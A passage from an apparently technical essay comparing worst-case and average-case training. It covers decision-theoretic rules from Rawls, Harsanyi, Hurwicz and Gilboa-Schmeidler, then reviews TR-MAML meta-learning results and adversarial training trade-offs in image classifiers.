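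Harsanyi also claims more broadly that maximin gives sensible advice only where it nearly agrees with expected utility, and that expected utility is right wherever the two differ substantially. His examples support this well when the chooser has at least a rough idea of the probabilities. When the chooser has none, Harsanyi's approach assigns equal probabilities, so the result depends on how someone divided up the possibilities. Splitting the odd task into ten separately listed variants would raise its share from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, which would move average-case training with equal weights from $w = 0.01$ to $w = 0.09$ but leave the min-max result unchanged. This insensitivity to the number of entries is a real advantage for a chooser who has no idea what the numbers mean, but a trainer with usage records does have some idea.

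### Rawls's reply and his conditions

Harsanyi wrote his paper in May 1973, and Rawls answered before it appeared in print. Part of his answer concerned an example in which a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Maximin gives priority to the worst-off, so the doctor would have to treat the cancer patient. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's decisions. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this reply "singularly inept". He argued that a health service allocating staff among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice, and that Rawls hadn't explained how many people must be involved before the principles change.

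Harsanyi has the stronger argument, at least for training. A learner with limited capacity can also devote it to a task where more effort achieves very little, and this is no less wasteful with a million tasks than with two.

But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also insists that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and defends the first independently of the second. The distinction carries over to machine learning, which uses the same formula for both purposes. A face-recognition system is certain to serve every demographic group. Someone who trains it for the worst-served group may simply think it unfair for that group to get much worse service, however small the group is. A robot, by contrast, may or may not meet rough ground. Training it for the worst case is a way of dealing with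 that uncertainty, so the frequency of rough ground matters a great deal. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the quarrel between Rawls and Harsanyi was itself moral, a clash of ideals that people mistake for a technical disagreement about decision theory.

As a rule for choice, Rawls never recommended maximin in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out the conditions he gave in *A Theory of Justice*:

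- The chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities, or only a very insecure one.
- The maximin option guarantees an outcome the chooser can live with, and the chooser cares comparatively little about doing better than that.
- Every other option could lead to an outcome the chooser could not accept.

Rawls also stressed that the choice of a society's principles is grave and that nobody can repeat or renegotiate it. He denied that this made his choosers timid by temperament; the outline of *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (Rawls, 1974) lists risk aversion "as a consequence, not as an assumption". His example of where maximin fails is a choice between a lottery that pays either 0 or $n$ and one that pays either $1/n$ or 1. With $n = 1{,}000$, maximin selects the second lottery because its worst payoff is 0.001 rather than 0, even though it can never pay more than 1 and the first can pay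 1,000. The encyclopedia points out that this choice would be sensible for someone who needed $1/n$ to stay alive.

Ordinary training rarely meets the condition about probabilities, because the data usually show roughly how often each task occurs. Deployment in an unfamiliar setting comes closer. But Rawls later gave this condition only a minor role, so knowing the frequencies isn't enough for a trainer to dismiss his argument.

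The three learners from the first section show when Rawls's conditions about acceptable outcomes hold. A has a mean loss of 4 and a worst loss of 12, B has 6 and 9, and C has 5 and 9. Suppose any loss above 10 makes the system unusable. Then A is unacceptable and the other two are acceptable, as Rawls requires. If the limit is 13, all three are acceptable and there is no reason to give up A's lower mean. If it is 8, none is acceptable and the worst-case rule can't guarantee a usable system. So the argument for maximin holds here only if the limit is between 9 and 12 and the trainer cares little about differences between losses below it. Most trainers do care about those differences, so they would prefer C to B for its lower mean.

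Repeated use is usually another argument against maximin. People use a learner many times, so its total loss is roughly proportional to its average loss, and engineers can retrain it after a failure. This argument doesn't hold when a single failure is fatal or irreversible. For example, a patient whose diagnosis the model missed doesn't benefit from its good average over other patients.

Harsanyi was willing to keep maximin as an approximation. He thought it was practical in studies of optimal taxation because it needed less detail about how much money is worth to different people. If such a study put the top income tax rate at 50 per cent, someone trying to maximise average welfare could infer that the right rate was probably a little lower. A min-max learner could similarly mark the cautious end of the range.

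### Rules between the average and the worst

Leonid Hurwicz proposed looking at the best case as well as the worst. In terms of losses, his criterion puts a weight $\lambda$ on the largest loss and $1-\lambda$ on the smallest:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\lambda \max_i \ell_i(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\min_i \ell_i(\theta)\Big].$$

This rule is the same as Wald's when $\lambda = 1$. Among the three learners, it selects A when $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and C when $\lambda$ is above 0.25.

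Hurwicz's criterion does much worse on the 100 tasks. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it is lowest at both $w = 0.2$ and $w = 0.8$, and it ranks the two equally because each has a worst loss of 0.64 and a best loss of 0.04. But at $w = 0.2$ only the odd task has the high loss, so the mean loss is 0.046, while at $w = 0.8$ the other 99 tasks have it and the mean loss is 0.634.

The criterion ignores how many tasks have a given loss because it was made for choices under complete ignorance about the state of the world. Arrow and Hurwicz set out to characterise such ignorance in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), their work grew out of a 1951 discussion paper by Hurwicz and characterises the rules that depend only on the best and worst cases. It makes sense for a completely ignorant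 chooser to ignore the number of tasks with a given loss, since that number may reflect only how someone drew up the list, but training a learner seldom involves such deep ignorance.

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, kept Wald's guarantee but loosened it. Their chooser considers only procedures whose maximum risk exceeds the minimax value by no more than a set amount, and among those picks the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from experience. For a learner with minimax loss $V$ and an allowance $c$, this means

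$$\min_\theta \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i \ell_i(\theta) \le V + c.$$

This is an improvement even with $c = 0$, because it chooses C over B. In the 100-task example, $V$ is 0.25. An allowance of 0.11 raises the cap to 0.36, which moves the learner from $w = 0.5$ to $w = 0.4$ and cuts the mean loss by 35 per cent.

The gain can be far larger when estimating a proportion. With 100 trials, the worst risk of $X/n$ is only 21 per cent above the minimax value. Anyone who accepts that increase can use $X/n$, and if $p$ is 0.01, its risk is about a twentieth of the minimax estimator's. The cap still holds if the guess that $p$ is small is wrong. For neural networks, nobody knows $V$ exactly, so a trainer may set a cap that no setting of the parameters can meet. A limit taken from the application, such as the loss of 10 above which a system is unusable, doesn't require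 knowing $V$, but it can also be unattainable.

A different compromise leaves the maximum in place and restricts the priors it covers. Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good discussed this approach, now called Γ-minimax, in the early 1950s. The chooser names a set $\Gamma$ of plausible priors and minimises the highest average loss under any of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in\Gamma}\;\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

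Budgets of uncertainty in robust optimisation similarly restrict the adversary. Suppose the trainer believes that the odd task makes up between 0.5 and 5 per cent of use. As long as $w$ is below 0.5, the average loss rises with the odd task's share, so only the upper bound matters, and $w = 0.05$ minimises the worst-case average loss. If the true share is 1 per cent, the average loss is 0.0115, which is 16 per cent above the lowest possible. Full min-max training would make it 25 times the lowest possible. But the bounded range reduces the loss on the odd task only from 0.98 to 0.90, so a trainer who can't tolerate a loss of 0.90 there needs to cap that task's loss.

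The two approaches can give the same result. If the adversary can freely reassign 39 per cent of the weight while the other 61 per cent keeps the ordinary frequencies, the learner settles at $w = 0.4$, as it did with a cap of 0.36.

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this kind of rule from axioms about preferences. They start from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. People are typically indifferent between the colours in either urn but prefer to bet on urn A. No single prior can produce this pattern, because it would have to give both black and red in urn B a probability below one half. A set of priors can produce it if each bet is valued by its lowest expected winnings. If black's share of urn B may be anything from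 40 to 60 per cent, a bet on either colour is worth $40 there, compared with $50 in urn A.

The paper proves that a person's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of priors such that the person ranks each option $f$ by

$$\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP.$$

Three of the axioms are common in decision theory: the person can rank all options consistently, small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference, and an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two allow for caution. The usual independence axiom requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option gives the same prospects in every state. They add uncertainty aversion, which requires that a mixture of two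 equally good options be at least as good as either one. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and may reasonably prefer that to betting on either colour directly.

This rule avoids the absurdity in Harsanyi's example. With the same utilities as before, a traveller who puts the chance of a crash somewhere between one in ten million and one in two million will fly, and one whose range extends to one in 500,000 will stay at home. Whether the caution is rational is another matter. Ellsberg's bets show how people choose, and a strict follower of expected utility can call the pattern a mistake. The theorem also leaves the width of the set open. It derives $C$ from preferences a person already has, so two people with the same evidence can satisfy every axiom with different sets. Read another way, as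 the paper suggests, $C$ is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, and the rule is then Wald's. (It is not the rule Leonard Savage proposed, which takes the worst case of regret instead of loss.)

The table gives the result of each rule for the 100 tasks and what a trainer has to supply besides the losses themselves.

| Rule | What the trainer supplies | $w$ | Mean loss | Worst loss |
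|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | A frequency for every task | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| Γ-minimax, odd task at most 5% | A range of frequencies | 0.05 | 0.0115 | 0.90 |
| Hurwicz, $\lambda = 0.2$ | The list of tasks and a weight for the worst case | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.046 or 0.634 | 0.64 |
| Hodges and Lehmann, cap 0.36 | Guessed frequencies and a cap | 0.4 | 0.162 | 0.36 |
| Wald | The list of tasks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

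Hurwicz's weight is the hardest of these inputs to justify, because a trainer cannot get it from data or from the application's requirements. The application can set a cap, as when a medical device must keep its error below a stated limit. Data can partly determine a range of frequencies. If 10 of 1,000 recorded uses were the odd task, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its share runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, and the Γ-minimax answer is $w = 0.018$. That interval allows only for sampling error, so if next year's users may differ from those in the records, the trainer still has to decide how much to widen it.

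## What worst-task training gained and lost in meta-learning

In 2020, Collins and colleagues compared TR-MAML with ordinary MAML on three sets of tasks, and two papers from 2023 and 2024 added more comparisons. All the experiments used small networks, such as ones with four convolutional layers for images or two hidden layers of 40 units for curves.

### The algorithm

Collins and colleagues define a task as a family of similar few-shot problems. In their handwriting test, each alphabet is a task, and telling apart 20 of its characters is one problem. This keeps the list of tasks short. If every set of five characters were its own task, the same data would contain about 20 trillion tasks. Grouping problems by alphabet also softens the worst case, because one very hard set of characters is averaged with the others from its alphabet.

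Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss that remains on task $i$ after one step of adaptation, averaged over the task's problems. TR-MAML gives each of the $n$ training tasks a weight $q_i$, which starts at $1/n$, and repeats five steps:

1. Draw $C$ tasks uniformly at random, and one problem from each.
2. Adapt $\theta$ to each problem with one gradient step, and measure the loss on fresh examples.
3. Move the shared starting point against the weighted gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\frac{n}{C}\sum_i q_i \nabla L_i(\theta)$, where the sum runs over the sampled tasks.
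4. Raise the weight of each sampled task in proportion to the loss from step 2, $q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,\frac{n}{C}L_i(\theta)$.
5. Replace the weights by the nearest set of non-negative numbers that sum to one.

The factor $n/C$ makes up for the tasks that a batch leaves out, so the estimates are right on average. Step 5 subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose four tasks have weights of 0.25, and step 4 adds 0.02 to the first and 0.06 to the second. The weights now sum to 1.08, so step 5 takes 0.02 from each and leaves 0.25, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.23. Over many batches, a task gains weight only if its loss is above the mean, and it gains at a rate of $\gamma$ times the difference.

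The published TR-MAML algorithm trains on every task in a batch and carries its task weights over from one batch to the next. Wang and colleagues instead describe it as sampling the worst task in a batch and training on that task. A method that did this would go wrong whenever the batch missed the hard tasks, as the learner in the 100-task example did. The discrepancy doesn't affect the complaint about conservatism, which concerns the min-max objective rather than the algorithm used to optimize it.

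The extra steps add little computation, and Collins and colleagues found that the method's running time did not differ significantly from MAML's. They also prove that the method converges. With convex losses, it achieves the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate mentioned earlier, the best possible for this kind of problem. The guarantee for neural networks is much weaker. After on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ steps, the method should reach a point where the weighted loss has a small gradient and the task weights are nearly the worst possible for the current parameters. The worst-task loss there can still be far above the lowest achievable.

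### Sine waves

In the first test, the learner sees five or ten points on a wave $a\sin(x-b)$ and has to predict the rest of it. Each task is a band of amplitudes 0.01 wide. Of the 100 training tasks, 95 are easy, with amplitudes from 0.1 to 1.05, and 5 are hard, with amplitudes from 4.95 to 5. The 490 test tasks cover the range from 0.1 to 5.

Large waves are harder partly because of scale. A learner that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of $a^2/2$ on a wave of amplitude $a$, which is 12.5 at an amplitude of 5 and 0.005 at an amplitude of 0.1. Training on the maximum error therefore gives almost no weight to small waves, however badly the learner does on them relative to their size.

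The table gives the squared errors on the test tasks, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over five trials.

| Points seen | Method | Mean error | Standard deviation across tasks | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | MAML | 1.02 ± 0.10 | 0.88 | 3.89 ± 0.83 |
| 5 | TR-MAML | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 0.43 | 2.82 ± 0.35 |
| 10 | MAML | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 0.54 | 2.57 ± 0.70 |
| 10 | TR-MAML | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.25 | 1.68 ± 0.43 |

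With five points, TR-MAML's worst error was 28 per cent lower and its mean error 7 per cent higher. Mean error rose by about 0.07 for each unit reduction in worst error, or by 0.12 with ten points. The intervals for the means overlap in both cases, so the true increase could be zero. On these figures alone, TR-MAML seems to reduce the worst error with little harm to the mean.

But the test conditions favoured TR-MAML. Only 5 per cent of the training tasks had amplitudes above 1.05, compared with 81 per cent of the test tasks. A min-max learner should benefit from such a large shift towards harder tasks, yet TR-MAML still had a slightly higher mean error than MAML. Collins and colleagues report that TR-MAML sacrificed average performance for worst-case performance on the training tasks, though they show this only in a graph.

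Wang and colleagues plotted the errors by wave amplitude. MAML had large errors above an amplitude of about 2. TR-MAML had smaller errors there but larger ones on small waves, as expected from its min-max objective, and this left many tasks with moderate errors.

Collins and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss for new tasks, but like the guarantee for learner B, it covers only mixtures of the training tasks. A wave with an amplitude of 3 is not a mixture of waves with amplitudes of 1 and 5, so the bound doesn't apply to about four fifths of the test tasks. The lower worst error on those tasks has been shown only by experiment.

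Wang and colleagues reprint the five-point results but give TR-MAML's worst error as 2.28 ± 0.35 instead of 2.82 ± 0.35. The identical margin suggests that someone swapped two digits. The misprint raises TR-MAML's apparent improvement over MAML from 1.07 to 1.61 and makes their own method, DR-MAML, look worse by comparison than it should.

### Alphabets

The second test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. In a "20-way, 1-shot" problem, the learner sees one drawing of each of 20 characters from the same alphabet and must recognise other drawings of them. Collins and colleagues trained on 25 alphabets and tested on both those and 20 new ones. The table gives percentage accuracies over three runs, with MAML's first and TR-MAML's second.

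| Problem | Training alphabets, mean weighted by frequency | Worst training alphabet | New alphabets, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way, 1-shot | 98.4, 97.4 | 82.4, 95.0 | 93.5, 93.1 |
| 10-way, 1-shot | 98.5, 95.6 | 54.5, 89.5 | 85.9, 83.6 |
| 10-way, 5-shot | 99.1, 98.5 | 70.1, 96.2 | 92.1, 93.8 |
| 20-way, 1-shot | 99.2, 92.2 | 33.9, 82.4 | 67.6, 74.3 |
| 20-way, 5-shot | 99.7, 98.5 | 50.3, 94.6 | 80.0, 87.6 |

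The loss is easiest to see in the 20-way, 1-shot row. Accuracy on the training mix fell by 7 points, raising errors from 0.8 to 7.8 per cent, while accuracy on the worst training alphabet rose by 48.5 points. With five drawings of each character instead of one, the loss shrank to 1.2 points and the gain was still 44 points. This fits the earlier point that tasks compete less when the learner can adapt more fully to each.

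On new alphabets, TR-MAML had the higher mean in three of the five rows. It was 2.3 points lower in the 10-way, 1-shot test, where the confidence intervals do not overlap, and 0.4 points lower in the 5-way test, a difference well within the intervals. Collins and colleagues explain the gains by suggesting that MAML may overfit to the most frequent alphabets. This is plausible, but their comparison changed two things at once.

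MAML chose alphabets in proportion to the number of different problems each one could supply, while TR-MAML chose them all equally often. For 20-way problems, an alphabet with 40 characters contains about 138 billion sets of 20, and one with 22 characters contains 231. MAML would train on the larger alphabet about 600 million times as often, so in 60,000 steps with eight problems each it would almost certainly never train on the smaller one. For 5-way problems, it would train on the larger alphabet only about 25 times as often.

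MAML's 33.9 per cent may therefore come from an alphabet it was rarely trained on. Its lowest accuracy on any new alphabet was higher, at 49.7 per cent.

The comparison needed a third learner, trained for the average case with every alphabet drawn equally often. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 48.5 points came from training for the worst case and how much from seeing the small alphabets at all. TR-MAML may have stayed fairly close to such a learner, because its weights changed slowly. In the 20-way tests they started at 0.04 and $\gamma$ was 0.00001, so an alphabet whose loss stayed 0.1 above the mean would have needed about 40,000 of the 60,000 steps to double its weight. In the five-point sine test, both methods drew tasks equally often and the weights could change much faster, so a task whose loss stayed 1 above the mean would have doubled its weight in about 100 steps.

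Whether TR-MAML gave up average performance also depends on how the average is weighted. In the 20-way, 1-shot test, MAML's mean accuracy was 7 points higher when the alphabets were weighted by their training frequencies. With all 25 training alphabets weighted equally, TR-MAML's was 13.5 points higher, at 90.0 per cent against 76.5. If a share $s$ of use is spread equally over the alphabets and the rest follows the training frequencies, TR-MAML has the higher mean accuracy once $s$ exceeds about a third. The training frequencies only count possible sets of characters, so they are a poor guide to how often anyone would need to read each alphabet. Equal weights seem at least as reasonable for this dataset.

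Finer comparisons are risky because the published tables are labelled inconsistently. In their preprint, Collins and colleagues label the means for new alphabets as counting every alphabet equally, but in the conference version they label the same figures as weighted by frequency. It is therefore unclear which of the two means improved.

Wang and colleagues later added tail averages, which cover the worst half of the tasks. For MAML on the training alphabets in the 20-way, 1-shot test, the tail average was 80.9 per cent, which is inconsistent with both overall means. The equally weighted mean was 76.5 per cent, and the worst half cannot average more than the whole. The mean weighted by frequency was 99.2 per cent, so the worst half would have to average at least 98.4 per cent, because the other half cannot exceed 100 per cent. The tail averages probably come from a separate evaluation.

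### Photographs

For the conference version, Collins and colleagues added mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They divided 64 training classes at random into eight tasks of six to ten classes, and 36 test classes into four tasks of nine. In each problem, the learner must tell apart five classes after seeing one photograph of each.

| Tasks | Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst-task accuracy (%) |
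|---|---|---|---|
| Training | MAML | 70.1 ± 2.2 | 48.0 ± 4.5 |
| Training | TR-MAML | 63.2 ± 1.3 | 60.7 ± 1.6 |
| Test | MAML | 46.6 ± 0.4 | 44.7 ± 0.7 |
| Test | TR-MAML | 48.5 ± 0.6 | 45.9 ± 0.8 |

On the training tasks, TR-MAML lost 6.9 points of mean accuracy and gained 12.7 points on the worst task, a much worse trade-off than on Omniglot. On the test tasks it improved both measures, although the intervals for the worst task overlap slightly. All four test tasks have nine classes, so the mean is the same whether the tasks are weighted equally or by their number of problems. The 1.9-point gain in the mean is therefore the clearest sign that worst-task training can improve average accuracy on new tasks.

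The sampling may have mattered here too. A task with ten classes contains 252 five-class problems, and a task with six classes contains 6. If MAML again drew tasks in proportion to the number of problems they contained, the largest task made up 38 per cent of its training and the smallest 0.9 per cent. Because the classes were grouped at random, size was the main systematic difference between the tasks, so worst-task training may have mostly corrected for differences in size.

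Both later papers repeat these means and worst-task accuracies, identical to the first decimal place. The result appears in three papers but comes from one experiment with three runs.

### Pendulums, random curves and a robot

The sine, Omniglot and photograph tests all changed the tasks between training and testing. The pendulum test in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring what worst-task training loses when the range of tasks stays the same. The learner gets 10 or 20 observed movements of a pendulum and has to predict how it will move next. Every pendulum has a different mass and length, and training and testing use the same range of both. The paper reports that TR-MAML did well in the worst case on 529 unseen pendulums but sacrificed too much average performance. It shows the errors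 in a bar chart but sets no threshold for "too much".

The same two papers also tested the worst-case objective on conditional neural processes. These networks take the examples as input and output a prediction with its uncertainty, without a gradient step for each new task. The table compares the average-trained version with the worst-case version, and includes a robot test that used MAML and TR-MAML. The tail average covers the worst 30 per cent of tasks for sine waves and the worst half for the others.

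| Test | Training | Mean | Tail average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, error | Average-case | 0.09 | 0.24 | 2.71 |
| Sine waves, error | Worst-case | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| Pendulum, error | Average-case | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.51 |
| Pendulum, error | Worst-case | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Random curves, log-likelihood | Average-case | −0.22 | −0.50 | −1.35 |
| Random curves, log-likelihood | Worst-case | −0.80 | −0.87 | −1.08 |
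| Robot, reward | Average-case | −16.6 | −24.2 | −46.9 |
| Robot, reward | Worst-case | −36.8 | −52.1 | −81.3 |

The first two tests, from Lv and colleagues, are evidence against the complaint that worst-case training makes learners overly conservative. On sine waves, it cut the worst error by 44 per cent and raised the mean by only 0.01. On the pendulum, it cut the worst error by 18 per cent and again raised the mean by 0.01. The mean may have risen so little because neural processes adapt more fully than MAML. Their mean error on sine waves was 0.09 after five examples, compared with about 1 for MAML, and a learner that can identify nearly every wave has little need to favour some over others.

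The random curves from Wang and colleagues gave the opposite result. The score here is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the learner assigned to the true values, so higher is better. Worst-case training raised the worst score by 0.27 but lowered the mean by 0.58, more than twice as much. The tail average also fell, from −0.50 to −0.87, so even a user who met only the harder half of the curves would have been better off with ordinary training.

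The learner achieved this by overstating its uncertainty. In the plots, its error bands are too wide and its predictions miss the trend of the curves. Wide bands help avoid very low scores and reduce good scores only slightly. If a learner doubles the standard deviation of a normal prediction, its log-likelihood falls by 0.69 when the prediction was exactly right and rises by 2.68 when the true value is three of the original standard deviations away. When the objective depends only on the worst curve, the gain on that curve outweighs any number of small losses elsewhere. Some curves were probably unpredictable for any learner, because a handful of points doesn't determine their shape.

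In the robot test, a simulated point has to reach a goal on a plane, and the learner adapts after some exploratory attempts. TR-MAML did worse than MAML on every measure, including the worst of 100 goals. (The table in the 2023 paper labels these results as neural processes, but the text identifies them as MAML and TR-MAML.) A learner that had really minimised its worst loss should not lose to MAML in the worst case, so this is more a failure of training than a sacrifice of average performance for worst-case protection. Wang and colleagues call the result unstable and blame the large differences in performance between tasks. Noisy rewards may also have contributed, because step 4 raises a task's weight as much for an unlucky attempt as for a hard goal. Lv and colleagues left TR-MAML out of their learning curves for the robot, citing its poor and unstable performance.

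### How rare the worst tasks were

Wang and colleagues complained about worst cases that almost never happen, and most of these experiments contain none. The hard sine waves made up 5 per cent of the training tasks, and the smallest photograph task supplied about one problem in a hundred. Only the 20-way Omniglot tests had tasks that rare, and their rarity came from counting combinations of characters. None of the tests resembles the one-in-a-million version of the 100-task example, where min-max training did the most damage. The modest drops in performance on sine waves and photographs therefore don't show that TR-MAML would be safe to use on a long list of tasks that includes some very rare and very odd ones.

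Collins and colleagues acknowledge that attention to the worst case "does not come for free", and that average performance may suffer if some tasks are far enough from the rest. They also concede that the method cannot defend against deliberately corrupted tasks. For such settings, they suggest minimising the worst loss only over the share of tasks known to be sound, which requires knowing that share.

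## The cost in classifiers, subgroup training and language models

Researchers have measured how much worst-case training reduces average performance far more thoroughly in image classifiers than in meta-learners. In some tests with subgroups and language models, the reduction was close to zero, and in others the training had no benefit.

### Altered images

In an image classifier the adversary usually controls the pixels. The standard defence is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* set out in 2017 as

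$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $S$ is the set of changes the adversary may make, typically any change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value. The objective takes the maximum over changes to each image and then averages over images, so a rare kind of image is weighted by how often it occurs, unlike a rare task in TR-MAML. But the objective ignores how often attacks occur, and treats every image as if someone had altered it in the worst permitted way.

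Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a neural network. Training instead changes an image in several small steps that each raise the loss, cuts back any change larger than $\varepsilon$, and uses the changed image to update the parameters. The 2017 paper restarted this search from 100,000 random points on each of several images and repeatedly reached similar losses, which suggests the search gets close to the worst case. Its network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46 per cent of images correctly under attack.

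Adversarial training lowers classifiers' accuracy on clean (unaltered) images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent and mean drops in percentage points.

| Test and permitted change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in clean accuracy, all matches | Drop, identical designs only |
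|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The 17.5-point drop on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, looks too large. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model 20.2 points below its matched network, which implies that the matched network scored 95.3 per cent. But the paper gives that same score for the network on CIFAR-10, a much easier test, and a comparable ordinary network gets about 81 per cent on CIFAR-100. The 14-point figure is more reliable, though it comes from only ten models. However, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, which probably makes their drops smaller than they would be with equal data.

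Whether these drops are excessive depends on how common attacks are. An ordinary network gets almost every attacked image wrong. If we treat its accuracy on those images as zero and use the drops measured between networks of identical design, the average robust model makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks exceed roughly 13 per cent of inputs on CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, 15 per cent on ImageNet and 30 per cent on CIFAR-100. Those rates are far higher than most photo-sorting software would face. A malware detector is different, because its opponents choose how often to attack and have more reason to do so if attacks work.

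Further gains in protection also require larger losses elsewhere, as in the 100-task example. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that when an already robust CIFAR-10 network faced a stronger adversary later in training, its clean accuracy fell from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent and its accuracy under attack rose from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent. The 0.2-point gain is about 20 test images and could easily be chance. By the first of the two tests for "overly conservative", this is the clearest failure among the image results.

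### Whether the loss is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no learner can avoid the loss. In their construction, each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature that equals the label 95 per cent of the time, and many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time.

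An adversary who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to $-0.03$ times the label, so their average gives the wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature has size 1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can have high accuracy both on clean data and under this attack. If its clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most $19\delta$, so 99 per cent on clean data allows at most 19 per cent under attack. To exceed 95 per cent on clean data, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. But an attacked example whose strong feature is right looks just like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The bound has a factor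 of 19 because examples with a right strong feature are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one. More data can't help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) similarly proves that, except in one special case, adversarial training reduces the clean accuracy of a simplified version of the networks behind language models, even with unlimited data.

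*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" in real image collections, because images of different classes lie too far apart for the permitted changes to confuse them. If any two images with different labels are more than twice the permitted change apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image in the collection is right on all of them, even after an attack. No such classifier exists in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes overlap. The argument shows that a good classifier exists for the images in the collection, but not that training on a finite sample will find one that also works on new images.

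*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's alternative proposal that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. It also describes what happens as the adversary's strength, $\varepsilon$, shrinks to zero. Adversarial training then converges to a classifier that has the shortest boundary between the classes among those that are most accurate on clean data. In this limit, the adversary affects only the choice among equally accurate classifiers.

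The evidence on whether more data helps is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but that the benefit shrank and then reversed as they added examples. Extra unlabelled images seem to help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinary classifier to label them, then trains the robust classifier on both the original and the newly labelled images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists this among the methods that improve the trade-off.

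*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited data and computing power. People also score about 90 per cent on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label. Those images fall outside the problem the adversary was meant to represent, and training on them teaches the learner to give wrong answers.

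The theorem proves that a loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, but the image benchmark results don't show whether the loss in image classifiers is. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024. Better network designs account for some of that rise, but at least part of the earlier loss was due to the methods used. Still, of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could match with ordinary counterparts, only two were more accurate than their counterparts, each by 0.4 percentage points.

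### Softer objectives for images

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after a permitted change to the image. In Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, the error under attack is 46.6 per cent, made up of 12.5 points of natural error and 34.1 of boundary error.

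The paper's method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}D\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

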